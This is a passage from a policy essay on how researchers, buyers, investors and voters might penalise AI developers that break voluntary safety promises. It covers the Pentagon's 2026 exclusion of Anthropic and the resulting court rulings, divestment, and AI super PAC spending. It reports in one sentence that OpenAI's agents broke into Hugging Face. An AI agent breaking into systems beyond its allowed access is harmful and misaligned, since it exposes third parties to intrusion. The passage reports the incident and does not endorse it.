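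One proposal for a stronger sanction is a conditional pledge by researchers at several developers to refuse certain work. If the pledge also covered a rival's staff, the refused work would not simply go to that rival.

A pledge by researchers would need a different kind of threshold from one by customers. If Turner is right that a few people matter most, 500 signatures from junior engineers could threaten a developer less than 20 from the people who lead its training runs. The threshold could depend on both number and seniority, for example half of the senior researchers at each of three developers. The organisers would have to keep names secret until the threshold was met, because an employer that learned them early could give the most important signers a raise or move them off the project.

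Turner's private arrangement at Google was a small pledge of this type, in which several senior employees would take a stand if Dean did. It depended entirely on Dean and had no deadline or public trigger, so nobody had to decide on a particular day. Researchers could avoid this by tying their pledge to a missed deadline for a safety report. If a promise is harder to check, they would be the best judges of whether the company had kept it, but they would have to agree beforehand on who among them decides.

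## Withholding contracts and investment

Researchers who join a pledge withhold their own work, but campaigners who want to cut off a developer's income usually have to persuade whoever controls the money, such as a government department, university, pension fund or large company. These buyers and investors can withhold far more than any individual, but purchasing rules, trustees and budgets limit the reasons they can act on.

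### Putting the promise in the contract

A public body that wants an AI system usually publishes a tender, which describes what it needs and how it will choose between bids. The body can make a safety requirement a condition of bidding, give points for meeting it, or write it into the contract.

The harshest option is to restrict who can bid. A city could, for example, refuse to consider any model whose developer has not published a safety report. But when few suppliers qualify, the city pays more or gets no bids, so officials tend to set few such conditions.

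Scoring bids partly on safety is gentler than refusing a contract outright, but it can still cost a developer money. Suppose a university gives up to 60 points for price, 30 for quality and 10 for safety reporting. The cheapest bid gets all 60 price points, and more expensive bids get proportionally fewer. Two developers offer equally good models at $10 million each. One gets all 10 safety points, but the other has stopped publishing the reports it promised and gets only 2. To catch up, the developer that broke its promise has to cut its price to about $8.7 million, which costs it about $1.3 million on this one contract. Whichever developer wins, the university gets an equally good model for no more than $10 million.

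In the European Union, Directive 2014/24/EU governs most large public purchases and requires conditions and bid scoring to relate to what the buyer is purchasing. Its preamble rules out demands about a bidder's general corporate policy. A hospital can therefore ask for test results on the model it will use, but it would have a weak legal basis for demanding that the developer keep a promise to pause training future models, because it isn't buying those.

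A buyer's contract could require the developer to give 90 days' notice before weakening its safety framework, and let the buyer leave without penalty when the developer does so. The developer could still weaken the framework, but the buyer's threat to leave would be more credible because leaving would cost less. The buyer also wouldn't have to argue over whether the change broke a promise. Many organisations buy models through a cloud company or contractor, so their contracts would have to oblige that supplier to offer another developer's model.

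### When a public buyer may refuse a bidder

Without such a clause, a public buyer needs a legal reason to reject the best bid. In US federal purchasing, an official must find the winning bidder "responsible", meaning able to do the work and with a satisfactory record of performance, integrity and business ethics. The official could in theory count a broken safety promise against a developer's integrity. But the developer can challenge the decision, and it has a good argument if it openly revised a voluntary policy by following its own amendment procedure.

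Debarment goes further, shutting a company out of all federal contracts, generally for up to three years. The usual grounds are fraud, bribery and similar offences, or a serious failure to perform a government contract, but officials can also cite any other cause serious enough to put the company's present responsibility in doubt. They normally have to notify the company and hear its objections. They may debar a company only to protect the government, not to punish the company, so a developer that dropped a promise two years ago and has since behaved well is a poor candidate.

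Article 57 of the European directive works similarly. Buyers must exclude companies convicted of crimes such as corruption, fraud and money laundering. They may also exclude a company for other reasons, including "grave professional misconduct" that makes its integrity questionable. The EU's Court of Justice has read that phrase broadly, to cover wrongful conduct that damages a company's professional credibility. Misleading buyers about safety tests might well qualify. Announcing a weaker policy almost certainly would not, because the buyer would have to show that the change was wrongful and grave.

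If a developer breaks a promise written into a public contract, other public buyers may be able to exclude it. Article 57 allows this when the company performed the earlier contract so badly that the buyer ended it early, obtained damages or imposed a comparable penalty. Breaking one university's clause could therefore count against a developer in tenders across Europe for the next three years. But if the university lets the breach go to save itself trouble, later buyers have nothing to cite. The company can become eligible again by paying compensation and showing that it has fixed the problem, which gives it a reason to put things right that a permanent ban would not.

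Private universities, hospitals and companies can mostly refuse any supplier for any reason once their contracts allow it. Campaigners may find them easier to persuade because nobody has to prove misconduct.

### What states and cities cannot do

American campaigners have often asked states and cities to use their purchasing to oppose abuses elsewhere. In 1996 Massachusetts barred its agencies from buying from companies that did business in Burma, where a military government was abusing human rights. Under an exception, these companies could still bid for contracts, with a 10% penalty on their bids, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council (2000)* (2006).

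Congress passed its own sanctions on Burma three months later. The National Foreign Trade Council, a business group, challenged the state law, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down on a narrow ground in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000). According to FPRI's *Foreign Affairs Federalism and Well Meaning Mischief* (2000), the federal sanctions covered many of the same issues but gave the president more flexibility, so the state's fixed rule interfered with them. Spiro (2000), in *U.S. Supreme Court Knocks Down State Burma Law*, doubted that the decision would be the last word on states acting in foreign affairs.

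*Crosby* doesn't stop a state from preferring AI developers that publish safety reports. But a court could strike down that preference under *Crosby* once Congress legislates on the same subject, or if the state's rule touches foreign policy, for example by excluding Chinese developers. A state that refused to buy from developers because they supplied the Pentagon would probably have a weaker case than Massachusetts had in *Crosby*.

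Wisconsin once refused to buy from companies that had violated federal labour law three times in five years, arguing that it was simply choosing its suppliers. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 1986, ruling that the state was punishing conduct that federal law already governed. A city is therefore in a stronger legal position when it asks for something it needs as a customer, such as evidence that the model it is buying is safe, than when it penalises a developer for its general conduct. European law also pushes buyers towards the first approach.

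### How the Pentagon cut off Anthropic

In 2026 a much larger buyer, the Pentagon, used its purchases to punish Anthropic for keeping limits on military use of its model, Claude. The two had signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The military's terms for using Claude ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see how the military used the model. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts these events.

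That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Lin later observed that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

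Anthropic removed its pause commitment, its best-known promise, on the day of that meeting. According to its head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth said nothing about Claude being unsafe. Hegseth wanted the company to drop two more limits and was not concerned that it had withdrawn the pause commitment.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, suspended Claude on its shared platform that day, and the government's personnel office blocked access. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week.

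The justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo on the risk dated 2 March and written by Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Losing the agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $25 million a quarter. The company estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the value of the whole agreement. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had nevertheless risen. Lin attributed the company's resilience to her 26 March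 order suspending the measures.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, which Anthropic distinguished in its appeal brief.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | Section 3252, on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk the law covers | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation by any person, whatever the motive |
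| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Effect | The wider bans on agencies and contractors fell | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

In California, Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public and had denied the company a hearing. She also found that Hegseth had no power to order a "secondary boycott", her term for the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. Florida's farmworkers also put pressure on growers through their customers, but those customers, such as Taco Bell, were free to refuse, which a defence contractor could hardly do with the Pentagon. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another AI supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

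The appeals court in Washington had already refused in April to suspend the other designation, and it upheld the designation in September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had shown that it could not alter a model already in use, but the majority answered that the military would need new versions, which Anthropic shapes in training. The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions were good but thought them irrelevant under the 2018 law. They also concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

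Judge Karen Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever developer replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. Her reading seems better suited to a law about sabotage, since saboteurs don't normally disclose their plans in a contract.

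AFPI, a think tank allied with Trump, makes the best case for the Pentagon. It argues that a company may turn down military business but cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping a veto over lawful operations. That is a good reason not to buy from Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer agreed that a government unhappy with the model can simply not buy it. The dispute is over what the government did beyond declining to buy.

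In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

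The episode is strong evidence that buyers can change what developers promise. One clause in the Pentagon's standard terms got most of the leading American developers to accept military uses that some of them had once ruled out. A buyer of similar size could use such a clause to demand safety reports instead of looser limits. But the episode also shows that campaigners cannot count on the largest buyer's support. Developers that saw what happened to Anthropic may now hesitate to make promises that a government might resent.

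### Which buyers would carry out a threat

The Pentagon had advantages that few buyers share. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI agreed to supply the department within hours of the deadline. He also wanted the same clause from every other developer so, like the chain store with rivals in many towns, he had reason to fight the first one that refused. Lin concluded that Hegseth and Trump had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Even so, the exclusion was hard to maintain. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and in April, according to news reports that Lin cites, its National Security Agency began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity abilities.

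Most of the buyers whom campaigners can reach are much smaller, and their costs of leaving vary.

| Buyer | Cost of refusing or leaving | When the threat is believable |
|---|---|---|
| University or city using a general chatbot | Low, because rivals offer similar products | When the contract comes up for renewal |
| Hospital with a model inside clinical software | High, because it must test the replacement for patient safety | When it is replacing the software anyway |
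| Company that runs on one developer's model | High | Rarely, unless it has already tested a second model |
| Body that buys for many institutions | Low for each member | When it renegotiates the shared agreement |
| Insurer covering the developer | None, if a higher premium covers the extra risk | Whenever it expects more claims |

A QuitGPT supporter wants the University of Edinburgh to cancel a contract worth over a million dollars a year. In the earlier example, a permanent sanction had to cost a developer $125 million a quarter, or $500 million a year. Reaching that total would take nearly 500 cancellations of this size, which a campaign is unlikely to win through individual petitions.

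Bodies that buy on behalf of others can withhold contracts with fewer separate decisions. When the General Services Administration suspended Claude on its shared platform, one decision affected many agencies. A purchasing group for universities could do the same with a single clause about safety reports, and no member could free ride by keeping the old terms. The group would have to resist pressure from members who liked the product, so the clause should take effect automatically when a report is, say, 30 days late.

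If skipping a test makes an accident more likely, an insurer will raise its price or refuse cover out of self-interest, whether or not it cares about the broken promise. Of the sanctions in the table, this one burdens the punisher least, but self-interest also limits it, because an insurer charges only for the claims it expects to pay. If a model helped someone cause a catastrophe, most of the victims might never recover anything from the developer, so the premium would reflect only a small part of the danger.

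Corporate customers reacted quickly to the Pentagon's designation because they feared for their own government contracts. A developer's withdrawal of a safety promise poses no comparable threat to them. They would be more likely to act if the withdrawal affected a duty they already have, such as a hospital's duty to its patients or a bank's duty to its regulator.

### Selling shares in protest

Investors can also withhold money, and campaigners against apartheid in South Africa tried this on a large scale. They asked universities, pension funds and others to sell their shares in companies that operated there. By the end of the 1980s about 150 educational institutions had done so, according to NextBillion's *Does Divestment Work?*

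Economists have since looked for the effect on share prices. In *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) studied legislation, shareholder pressure and companies' announcements that they were leaving South Africa, including market reactions to ten important political events between March 1985 and October 1986 (summarised in TIAS's *South Africa boycott was not as (financially) effective as perceived*, 2008). They found little discernible effect on the value of the banks and corporations involved, or on South African financial markets.

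The study gives two explanations for why divestment had little effect on share prices. Most of the companies did so little business in South Africa that leaving hardly mattered to them, and when principled investors sold their shares, investors who cared less bought them. The study measured prices, so it cannot rule out that divestment hurt South Africa's government in other ways, such as by isolating it politically. But it gives little support to the idea that investors can punish a company by lowering its share price.

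Selling existing shares is a weak sanction. When a pension fund sells Alphabet shares, Alphabet neither pays nor receives anything, and if the price dips, other investors buy until it recovers. Investors can cost a developer money only when it is selling new shares, which AI developers do more than most companies because computing is so expensive. If a developer sells $30 billion of new shares and some investors' refusal to buy on principle lowers the price by 2%, it raises $600 million less. If enough other investors will buy at the original price, it loses nothing. In 2026 the venture firm 1789 Capital, which is associated with Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment in Anthropic worth hundreds of millions of dollars over the Pentagon dispute, and Anthropic's valuation rose anyway.

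Refusing to invest can also be expensive for the investor. *Financial Implications of South African Divestment* found that a fund's risk and returns changed little if it sold only its shares in companies that did not comply with the Sullivan Principles, a code of conduct for American employers in South Africa. Selling its shares in every company with South African business had more serious consequences, partly because the remaining companies were much smaller on average.

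The narrower policy was also the better sanction, since a company could avoid it by following the code. A similar fund today could sell shares only in developers that had broken a published promise. But several leading developers belong to some of the largest companies in the world, a difficulty the earlier funds did not face. A pension fund that sold Alphabet and Meta would track the market noticeably less closely, and its trustees would have to justify any loss to pensioners. The fund's threat to sell is therefore not very believable, and a sale would hardly affect Alphabet.

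### Investors who stay

Investors who keep their shares can ask questions and vote. Since 2022 the World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks large companies on social goals, has run a coalition of investors and campaign groups that presses technology companies to publish principles for ethical AI and explain how they apply them. Fund managers who join give up only some staff time and goodwill.

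The consequences of ignoring the request are less clear. An investor can vote against directors or sell, but each member decides for itself whether to do so, and members can free ride as easily as in a boycott. The coalition's central request is also for companies to make promises. Google would have satisfied it by publishing AI principles in 2018, but it removed the limit on weapons seven years later. The coalition could use its members' shares more effectively by asking companies to notify shareholders before weakening a principle, a duty that investors can easily check.

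Shareholders can put requests of this kind to a vote. In February 2024 a proposal that Apple report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines won 37.5% of the vote, which is high for a proposal that management opposed. These votes are usually advisory in the United States, so even a majority would not have forced Apple to act. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold special shares that give them more than half of the votes, so no proposal can pass without their support. A large minority vote can still embarrass them. If founders hold 51% of the votes and oppose a proposal that wins 25%, it has won a majority of the votes they don't control.

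Investors have less reason than customers to punish a broken promise, because they share in the profit from it. If a developer gains $500 million by skipping tests it promised to run, a fund that owns 0.5% of the developer gains $2.5 million. Some investors argue that the largest funds should object anyway, because they own part of every company and would lose from damage to the others. Suppose the fund holds $500 billion of shares across the whole market, and skipping the tests adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that cuts the value of those shares by 10%. The fund's expected loss is $5 million, twice its gain, so it should want the developer to keep its promise.

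The argument is sound if the probability is right, but nobody can estimate such a small probability confidently. If it were one in 50,000, the fund would gain from the breach. Fund managers also earn their bonuses by beating rivals who own the same shares, so an accident that hurts every fund equally doesn't affect their bonuses. The largest funds therefore have some reason to punish a breach, but most probably won't until a visible accident makes the risk easier to believe.

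Some investors have used their position to support a developer that kept a limit. The Nathan Cummings Foundation, the Omidyar Network, Investor Advocates for Social Justice and others backed Anthropic in a brief to the Washington appeals court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They gave up little by doing so and are unlikely to have worried the Pentagon, but a developer deciding whether to keep a limit gains something from knowing that a few of its likely funders would approve.

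### When a developer sells shares to the public

A stock market listing gives outsiders more ways to hold a developer to its commitments. A company that sells shares to the American public has to file a document describing its business and the main risks to it. If that document contains a materially false statement, investors who lose money can recover damages from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. After listing, the company must publish quarterly and annual reports and disclose certain important events within four business days. A developer that tells investors it tests every model before release has a much stronger reason to run those tests than one that has only made the claim in a blog post.

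A developer can weaken this protection by warning investors that it may change its safety policies at any time, because a later change would then not make its statements false. A false statement is also material only if a reasonable investor would have cared about it, and a company can argue that investors cared about revenue rather than safety. The duties therefore work best against hidden breaches, which outsiders find hardest to detect, and do little about an open withdrawal from a commitment.

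The sale itself may be a better moment to apply pressure, because the developer has to persuade thousands of cautious investors within a few weeks, its staff are waiting to sell their own shares, and the date is known in advance. King found that a boycott announcement lowered the target's share price by half a percent on average. A fall of that size would cost a developer $150 million if it were selling $30 billion of new shares. To cancel out the $500 million gain in the earlier example, critics would have to lower the price by about 1.7%, more than three times the average.

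Few critics could lower the price of a developer's share sale by protesting. They might do it by publishing evidence that the developer had misdescribed its safety testing, because investors would then wonder what else it had misdescribed. Unlike a customer, someone with such evidence can act alone. A fall in the share price after the sale would cost the developer much less until it needed to raise more money, because it would already have the proceeds.

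## Votes and campaign money

Voters have to sanction developers through politicians, because developers do not stand for election and voters cannot cut off their income the way buyers can. If the sanction works, voters turn against politicians who let developers break promises, the politicians threaten to pass a law, and developers keep their promises to avoid the law. The last step has the most research behind it.

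### Keeping promises to avoid a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, argued that companies restrain themselves to stop the public from demanding regulation. Organising for a law takes time and money, so people will do it only if the law would improve on what companies already do by enough to justify the effort. Companies therefore need to restrain themselves just enough that organising isn't worthwhile.

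Suppose a strict safety law would be worth $100 million to the public, and campaigning for it would cost $30 million. Companies can prevent it with voluntary measures worth a little over $70 million. If campaign groups already exist and campaigning costs only $10 million, the measures have to be worth over $90 million. If the groups disband and the cost rises to $80 million, measures worth a little over $20 million are enough, and companies can safely drop most of what they promised.

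Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat grew. But people who join such groups may also put pressure on companies as neighbours and customers, so the threat of regulation may not explain all of the cuts.

The theory also fits the timing of some withdrawals by AI developers. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, two weeks after President Trump took office and revoked his predecessor's order on AI. A year later, Anthropic listed governments' slowness to act among its reasons for removing the pause commitment, although Karnofsky gave that reason less weight.

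A voluntary promise may leave campaigners better or worse off, depending on how likely a law was. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models companies, campaigners and a regulator in a contest of endurance. Without an active regulator, companies restrain themselves to prevent or end boycotts, which benefits campaigners and hurts companies. With an active regulator, companies restrain themselves to head off the law, which benefits companies and hurts campaigners because the promise delays regulation. On this reasoning, a promise helps campaigners more in Washington, where a strict federal law is unlikely, than in Brussels, where the AI Act already exists.

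Companies can head off a law with fairly weak promises if almost all of them join in. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes. Even modest programmes reduced all three groups' support for strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry took part. The later journal version makes a weaker claim, that the effect was strongest when all companies joined.

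The commitments that sixteen companies signed in Seoul may therefore have protected AI developers from regulation better than any one company's framework could. By the same logic, a developer that openly breaks its promises makes regulation of all developers more likely, which gives its rivals a reason to object. But they also have a reason to stay quiet, because when one developer drops a promise, the others can more easily do the same.

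### What voters would have to do

Politicians will fear losing votes over a developer's broken commitment only if enough voters care about it to switch sides, can tell which candidate would hold developers to their word, and remember the breach on election day.

A senator on course to win by 52% to 48% loses if slightly more than one in 26 supporters switches to the opponent. In polls, far more people than that favour AI rules. In October 2025 Gallup reported that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security, even if this meant developing AI more slowly. The wording probably raised the figure, because it combined AI safety with data security, which almost everyone wants, and the only drawback it mentioned was one that few respondents would notice. The question also didn't measure whether respondents cared more about AI than about prices, health care or immigration, and politicians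 can safely ignore a popular view if the people who hold it vote on other issues.

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British research group, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and compared how willing they were to act. On a scale where the strongest result, for environmental harms, was set at 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, so concern about AI can lead to action. But a missed safety threshold is about as remote from daily life as extinction and takes longer to explain, so it would probably move fewer people to act than environmental harms or job losses.

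American voters have acted on harms close to home. In May 2026 Gallup found that seven in ten opposed data centres near where they live. On 3 November they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Those ballots removed two of the difficulties, because voters answered the question directly and did not have to compare candidates or remember anything.

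Local opposition to data centres can also slow developers down, and it stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. However, opponents object to electricity bills, water use and noise whether or not the developer has kept its safety promises, so their opposition, like a general boycott, doesn't specifically punish broken commitments.

### Two networks of AI money

Developers and their investors are trying to influence the same politicians, mainly through super PACs. These American political committees can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates.

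Leading the Future, the largest network, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whose other political donations helped prompt the QuitGPT boycott. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that it also aims to punish lawmakers who push for state rules.

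Public First, its rival, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money was spent on elections. Both networks support candidates from both parties.

Public First, the best-funded group supporting safety rules, depends partly on money from Anthropic, which withdrew its pause commitment, the best-known safety promise. Public First may well help pass laws that bind Anthropic along with everyone else, but it is unlikely to punish the company by running advertisements about the broken promise.

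### The Bores race

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former computer engineer. He had co-written the RAISE Act, the state law that turned developers' voluntary promise to publish safety frameworks into a legal duty. In 2026 he ran for Congress in a Manhattan district where the Democratic primary effectively decided the seat.

Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, report that Bores warned the spending against him would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI. He was describing the strategy of a chain store that fights one rival shop to deter others from opening.

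Leading the Future eventually spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million in his support. On 23 June he lost to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, whom CBS News projected as the winner that night (*Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*).

The result is weak evidence of whether voters want AI safety rules. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so people who cared about it could vote for either man, and voters in a crowded field had many other reasons to choose a candidate. Public First outspent its opponents by nearly two to one and still lost, which suggests that neither side's spending on the issue decided the race.

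It is harder to tell whether the attack frightened other lawmakers. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Bores, but the winner also supported safety rules. Still, a state legislator might notice that Bores lost after putting his name on the law, and decide to support regulation without sponsoring any. Bores later took a more positive view, saying the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026).

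### The November 2026 midterms

By Stan's account, AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle. The two main networks spent $50.7 million of that in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores alone. After the primaries they grew cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

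A campaign group can easily build an impressive record by backing safe candidates. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, on which the AI groups modelled themselves. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

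The closest races in which AI groups spent money are therefore more informative. The sums in the table come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Every candidate named in the table is a Republican.

| Race | What AI groups spent | Result for the Republican |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Nearly $4.1m for Darline Graham | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1m for Mike Rogers | Lost |
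| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | Lost |
| Iowa, Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, in the primary | Won |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques, in the primary | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary, then $612,000 against her | Lost |
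| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Lost |

AI groups lost most of these races because they had backed Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans, so the losses don't show that AI money repels voters. A guess that every Republican would lose would have been right in eight of the nine races. Friedman (2026), in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*, counts at least seven Senate seats that Democrats took from Republicans, and reads the result as a rejection of Trump and his party. Public First had a mixed record for the same reason, since the Republican it backed lost in Alabama and the Republican it opposed lost in Colorado.

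Isolating the effect of AI would require checking whether these Republicans did worse than similar ones whom no AI group had supported. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and nine races are too few to detect a small effect. Several of the sums are also tiny compared with the cost of a Senate campaign.

South Carolina had the race in which AI is most likely to have mattered. Leading the Future's affiliates made their biggest bet on a competitive general election there, and the Democrat, Annie Andrews, made an issue of AI by calling her opponent "Data Center Darline". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats in key races. The nickname may have won Andrews some votes, but Democrats also won in Kansas that year, so she might have won without it.

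White argues that super PACs get much of their influence from lawmakers' fear of them. Fairshake took credit when Sherrod Brown lost his Ohio Senate seat in 2024. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate, and he won. Legislators who want to regulate AI can now point to colleagues who won despite this kind of spending. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

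People who work in campaign finance told Sledge that the AI groups' caution showed they had realised how unpopular AI had become. That is plausible, and it would mean public opinion had already reduced the industry's political influence somewhat before anyone voted. The groups have not necessarily given up, however. Leading the Future still has $20 million, and it routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies. A watchdog says this broke disclosure rules. Voters find it harder to turn against a candidate's backers if they cannot see who the backers are.

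### No candidate ran on a broken promise

No prominent candidate in 2026 seems to have campaigned against a developer for breaking or withdrawing a specific promise. Andrews attacked data centres, and Bores and Lasher campaigned for safety rules in general. The closest politicians came was outside an election, when British parliamentarians signed PauseAI's letter about Google's late safety report.

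Candidates had little to gain from campaigning on Anthropic's change to its pause commitment. Few voters had heard of the commitment, and the opponent usually had no record on it, since no politician had voted to let Anthropic rewrite its policy. A candidate can more easily blame an opponent for voting against a safety law, because a recorded vote shows voters a difference between the candidates and the opponent cannot withdraw it. This is one reason for campaigners to get bills introduced even when they expect to lose.

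The same difficulty weakens the theory that developers keep promises to avoid a law. Developers need the public to be content enough not to organise, and people who never hear that a promise has been withdrawn stay content. Groups that track promises could change this by asking candidates a question they can answer in a sentence, such as whether they would require developers to give a year's notice before weakening a published safety policy.

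### Trump's change of tone

President Trump's remarks in autumn 2026 offer a rough test of whether public concern moves policy. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026).

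Concern about votes is an obvious explanation, since Trump's party was about to face an election in which AI was unpopular, but other things had changed too. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, so Trump was hearing about the danger from the companies themselves. He also put his director of national intelligence in charge of the task force, an odd choice if the main aim was to reassure voters about jobs and electricity bills.

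Trump's remarks after the election suggest that voters had not changed his policy. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). Public concern may have changed how he talked about AI for a few weeks, but it had not produced a federal rule that a developer needed to fear. A developer that watched only what the government did would have had no reason to revise its plans.

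### Years against weeks

Even a government that wanted to act would move slowly compared with AI developers. Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026. Voters could respond in November, but the Congress they elected does not take office until January 2027. Trump can veto its bills until January 2029, and Democrats would need Republican votes to override him. By contrast, Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

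The earlier example shows how much this delay matters. A developer stands to gain $500 million by breaking a promise. Suppose the breach makes a law more likely, and the law would take effect two years later and cost the developer $10 billion from then on.

| Quarterly discount factor | What the law costs the developer in today's money | How much the breach must raise the chance of a law |
|---|---|---|
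| 0.98 | $8.5 billion | 5.9 percentage points |
| 0.9 | $4.3 billion | 11.6 percentage points |
| 0.5 | $39 million | No increase is enough |

Few single breaches could plausibly raise the chance of a law passing by twelve percentage points. A developer that expects the race to end within months can ignore the prospect of a law, because even if one were sure to pass, the developer would lose less than a tenth of what it gains from the breach.

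A law also applies to every developer, so it does not put the one that broke its promise at a disadvantage to its rivals. That developer may even gain an advantage if it can comply more cheaply. This makes regulation a weak punishment for a particular breach. It is useful because it can replace the promise with a legal duty, as laws in California, New York and the European Union have begun to do for safety frameworks. State legislatures can do this sooner than Congress, which helps explain why Leading the Future wants national rules that override state laws.

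In some states, campaigners can also threaten to pass a law by ballot measure, without relying on candidates. In 2018 campaigners in California qualified a strict privacy measure for the November ballot, and the legislature passed a milder law within a week so that they would withdraw it. The campaigners had a written demand, a set voting date and the option of dropping the measure in return for a law. A ballot measure requiring AI developers to give notice before weakening a published safety policy would have the same advantages. Qualifying it would take many months, but voters would be deciding on the promise itself, which no candidate asked them about in 2026.

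## Complaints and lawsuits

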